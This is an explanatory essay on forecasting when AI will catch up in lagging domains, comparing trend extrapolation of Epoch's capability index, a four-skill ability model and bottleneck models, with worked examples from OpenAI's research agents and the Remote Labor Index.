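Because scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, a forecast of general ability is also a rough forecast for each benchmark. The forecaster extends the trend in a general measure such as the ECI, then uses the benchmark's S-shaped curve to turn the result into an expected score. Epoch AI publishes these curves for the benchmarks in its index.

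Suppose the frontier has an ECI of 166 and rises by 14 points a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the rate since September 2024. An invented test of event planning has a difficulty of 175 and a slope of 0.15. The expected score today is:

1 / (1 + e^(−0.15 × (166 − 175))) = 21%

In a year, the frontier will be at 180 and the expected score will be 68%. In two years, it will be at 194 and the expected score will be 95%. If people average 90% on the test, models will match them at an ECI of about 189.6, which is 175 + 2.20/0.15, where 2.20 is the logit of 90%. That is 23.6 points above today's frontier, or about 20 months away.

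The forecast depends heavily on the slope. If today's score is 21%, models will match people in 15 months with a slope of 0.20, but in 30 months with a slope of 0.10. Slopes on Epoch's scale vary by at least that much, and they are hardest to estimate for the benchmarks where models lag most, because nearly all the scores are close to zero. Ho and colleagues note that forecasting is especially difficult before models reach the steep part of the curve.

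This method also assumes that domains lag only because they are harder. It therefore predicts that as long as general ability keeps rising, every domain will eventually catch up, even one that developers have no interest in.

### How well have these forecasts done?

Ho and colleagues tested the first step by extending the trend in general ability from the start of September 2024. They deliberately chose the least favourable starting date, just before reasoning models arrived, and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. The forecast slightly underestimated the ability of the next year's models.

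Their forecast from late 2025 can now be roughly checked too. They expected general ability to keep rising by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points, judging by the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the two scales. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, that rate implies a frontier score of 164 in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166. By November, the forecast had reached about 166 and the highest actual score was 174. An update to the index probably accounts for about 3 points of that difference, since it raised Astra's score by that much. But even the fastest rate in the interval gives only 170 for November, so the forecast was too low again.

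The second step, from general ability to a particular benchmark, is riskier. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, Ho and colleagues' equation explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores, but they had estimated its curves from those same scores. The equation also made consistent errors for some models. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, it underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

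Zhu ran a stricter test by hiding each benchmark in turn and predicting its scores from the others. On the professional tasks, models' release dates and sizes explained only 46% of the variation, far less than a simple average of their other scores did. Three factors predicted slightly better than that average with linear methods, but worse with methods based on decision trees. These results are good evidence that general ability predicts scores on hidden benchmarks, but weaker evidence that it predicts future scores, because the models with hidden scores came from the same period as the rest.

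Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on later models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using pretraining computing power rather than a general factor as the predictor. From about 7,000 model versions, they estimated the score that only the best models reach on each of six benchmarks with a given amount of computing power. They fitted these limits on earlier models, then checked what share of later models stayed within them. On four benchmarks, that share was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. In mathematics, the limit kept rising, so a forecast based on the old relationship would have been too low.

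Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration in its measures may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. If progress in a lagging domain of this kind has not sped up, a forecast based on general ability will make the opposite error and predict improvement too early.

Something similar may have happened with AI research. Because the ECI tracks time horizons closely, forecasters can use it to estimate how long a task the newest models can handle. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these estimates with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He estimated that models could complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. The ECI-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

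Part of that difference comes from how people measured the tasks. METR times newcomers, and an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. Naam estimated the OpenAI figure himself and raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

### Four skills instead of one

A more direct approach is to measure and extrapolate each skill separately. In September 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, published an extension of the ECI that does this. It also includes people as test-takers alongside the AI models.

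A single scale handles people badly. Average adults do almost perfectly on VPCT's simple physical scenes but would be close to guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the reverse pattern. The Lab therefore gives each test-taker four abilities:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − D)))

Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's abilities, and a₁ to a₄ are positive weights for how much the benchmark depends on each one. The score from guessing is g, and D is the weighted total of these abilities at which the score is halfway between g and full marks.

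Suppose only two of the skills matter, puzzle-solving and science. A puzzle test gives puzzle-solving a weight of 2 and science a weight of 0.1. A science exam with four options per question gives them weights of 0.1 and 1. D is 1 for both tests.

| | Puzzle-solving ability | Science ability | Puzzle test | Science exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 0 | 3 | 33% | 91% |
| Average person | 1 | −2 | 69% | 29% |

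The person scores higher on one test and the model on the other, which can't happen if each has a single ability and higher ability always means a higher expected score.

The Lab derived the four skills from the calculation instead of choosing them in advance, and named them after the benchmarks that depended on each one most exclusively. The Lab also included nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. A "skilled generalist" is someone like a science graduate working outside their own field.

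To project each skill, the Lab took the record-setting models and extended their recent rate of progress, measured over a year and a half. These are its main results:

| Skill | Benchmarks that define it | Best models in August 2026 | Projected dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Above average people, about level with skilled generalists | Domain experts by spring 2027; top performers by mid-2028 |
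| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro, GBAEval | Just reaching skilled generalists | Committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA's science questions, FrontierMath, WMDP | Probably above every human group | Already passed |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Not known, because nobody had tested them | None |

The science result is better evidence of broad knowledge than of research ability. On WMDP's chemistry questions, for example, chemists with PhDs scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

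### How firm are these dates?

The dates rest on very little data. The Lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-takers and benchmarks, or about six scores per test-taker. With so many gaps, different sets of skills explain the scores equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets.

The Lab added two assumptions to settle this. It required some human groups to be at least as good as others at every skill, so experts could never rank below skilled generalists. It also assumed each new model in a family would probably improve on the last, unless the scores indicated otherwise. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four skills.

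But four of the ten runs still placed the human groups differently, much lower on agentic work and somewhat higher on fluid intelligence. In those runs, AI would soon pass every human group at agentic work, while the best models would still be below average people at fluid intelligence. The projected dates come from the other six runs, although both solutions fit the scores equally well. Even within those six, the 95% intervals extend several years past the projected dates, in some cases to 2035.

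The human comparisons are even weaker, because the Lab's list of human scores includes none for domain experts on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, the three benchmarks that define fluid intelligence. The experts' level must come from the ordering assumption and from tests that mainly measure other things. The list has no human scores at all for the three benchmarks that define agentic capabilities. Forecasting when AI will pass experts at these skills therefore requires guessing the experts' level as well as AI's progress.

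The projections also assume steady progress on the Lab's scale. Lewis's objection to such scales applies here. Progress that is steady on one scale can be uneven on another, which would change the projected dates.

The four-skill version predicted scores left out of the Lab's calculation far better than the single index did. But this only tests how well each version fills gaps in existing data. The Lab's list of future work includes forecasting from an older snapshot and comparing the results with newer models.

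### When one step holds back the rest

The four-skill equation adds abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. The Lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all of its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge on an answer. Real work often does require all of its skills at once. For example, an agent that is excellent at analysis will still fail if it can't open the file that contains the data.

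Bottleneck models describe such work. If a project consists of tasks that have to happen one after another, the overall speed-up is:

S = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + … + wₙ/sₙ)

Here wᵢ is the share of the original time that task i took, and sᵢ is how many times faster task i has become. When there are only two kinds of task and the speed of one is unchanged, computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law.

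Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI speeds up 90 hours of that work tenfold. Those 90 hours shrink to 9, but the other 10 remain, so the project takes 19 hours and is finished about 5.3 times faster. The unchanged work now takes up 53% of the total time, up from 10%. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 hours, so the overall speed-up could never exceed tenfold.

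Progress in the lagging part becomes more valuable as the rest improves. Doubling AI's speed again on the original 90 hours would raise the overall speed-up from 5.3 to 6.9, while doubling speed on the remaining 10 hours would raise it to 7.1.

The bottleneck is tighter if the tasks run in parallel and every finished product needs all of them, as on an assembly line. The slowest task then limits output, so if there are ten tasks, making the other nine ten times faster adds nothing.

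These formulas can be too pessimistic because they hold the organisation of the work fixed. People whose tasks AI has taken over can help with the slow ones, and a company can sometimes redesign a process to avoid the slow step altogether. Neither helps if the step is one that extra people can't speed up, such as waiting for a long experiment to finish.

### OpenAI's research agents

AI research is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because AI companies use their own models for it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

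Shorter and longer tasks improved by similar amounts. The longer tasks gained slightly less in percentage points but slightly more in logits, so it isn't clear whether they were catching up or falling further behind.

Success rates varied much more between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments that OpenAI uses to train and test models.

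Agents' performance looks more even when tasks are grouped into broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. That is a range of 26 points, compared with 54 for the narrower tasks.

Without help, agents complete 79% of monitoring tasks, 35% of launching tasks and 25% of tasks that involve writing code for running models. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success at one didn't affect the others, agents would complete all three only 7% of the time. Perfect monitoring would raise that to 9%, and a coding rate of 79% would raise it to 22%.

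All of these figures are OpenAI's measurements of its own products, and outsiders can't check them. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could account for some of the improvement. The choice of tasks could also explain the differences between kinds of work, if researchers delegate only the simplest monitoring but some of the hardest coding.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), which covers an earlier OpenAI report, describes the mechanism in the formula, by which tasks that are hard to automate could limit progress as they take up more of researchers' time. In June, agents worked fewer total hours than OpenAI's staff. By October, according to iXBT, they were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. Yet by OpenAI's version of the ECI, the frontier had risen by 16.4 points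 a year since August 2025, only modestly faster than Epoch's figure of 14 points a year.

A bottleneck is only one possible explanation for why so much extra work has produced so little extra speed. Agents may also get much less done in an hour than researchers do. In addition, most of the period came before the surge in agents' work, and better research takes months to produce a better model.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests the opposite. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a METR investigation, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and observed no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing. Anthropic redacted METR's detailed analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't judge that conclusion.

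A doubling is also too small to rule out a serious bottleneck. Suppose AI can't speed up 30% of the work at all. The overall speed-up could never exceed 3.3 times, but it would reach 2 times once the other 70% became 3.5 times faster. At that point, progress would still look as if nothing were limiting its acceleration.

### One lagging domain, three predictions

The Remote Labor Index is a useful test because all three methods apply to it. It is a set of freelance projects on which the best model succeeded only 15.8% of the time in mid-2026.

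Two results are enough to fit a rough curve with the general-factor method. GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, succeeded on 1.7% of projects, and Claude Fable 5, with an ECI of about 162.5 (the middle of its interval), succeeded on 15.8%. That implies a slope of 0.19 logits per ECI point. Claude Fable 5.2 is about 8.5 points above Fable 5, after allowing for the update to the index, so it should succeed on about 49% of projects. But Fable 5 also had more time and better software than GPT-5. If those advantages account for half of the gain in logits, the slope is half as steep and the prediction for Fable 5.2 is 30%.

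The four-skill model predicts that success on freelance projects will follow agentic ability rather than general ability. In its main solution, AI surpasses committees of experts at agentic work by mid-2027, which suggests that AI should match freelancers by about then. In the other solution, AI is about to surpass every human group, which is hard to reconcile with an AI model failing 84% of freelance projects.

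A bottleneck model could predict almost no change. Suppose a typical project requires understanding the brief, producing the files and checking how they look, and Fable 5 succeeds at these 95%, 80% and 20% of the time. It would complete about 15% of projects, close to its actual score. A successor that was perfect at the first two steps but no better at the third would complete only 20%. One that improved only at checking, to 60%, would complete about 46%. These rates are invented, but agents on the Remote Labor Index often failed to check and correct their own visual work.

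A score between 30% and 50% for Fable 5.2 would favour the general-factor method, especially if other developers' new models also landed near the curve. The four-skill model would gain support if, among models with the same ECI, those that were better at SWE-Bench Pro and GBAEval also did better on freelance projects. Scores that stayed below 20% while models improved on most other benchmarks would favour the bottleneck model.

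Researchers could test for a bottleneck without waiting for new models by having a person do the visual checking and tell the agent what looks wrong, while the agent does everything else. If the success rate rose from 16% to well over half, checking would be the bottleneck. If it barely rose, either another step would be the bottleneck or models would have to improve at many things at once.
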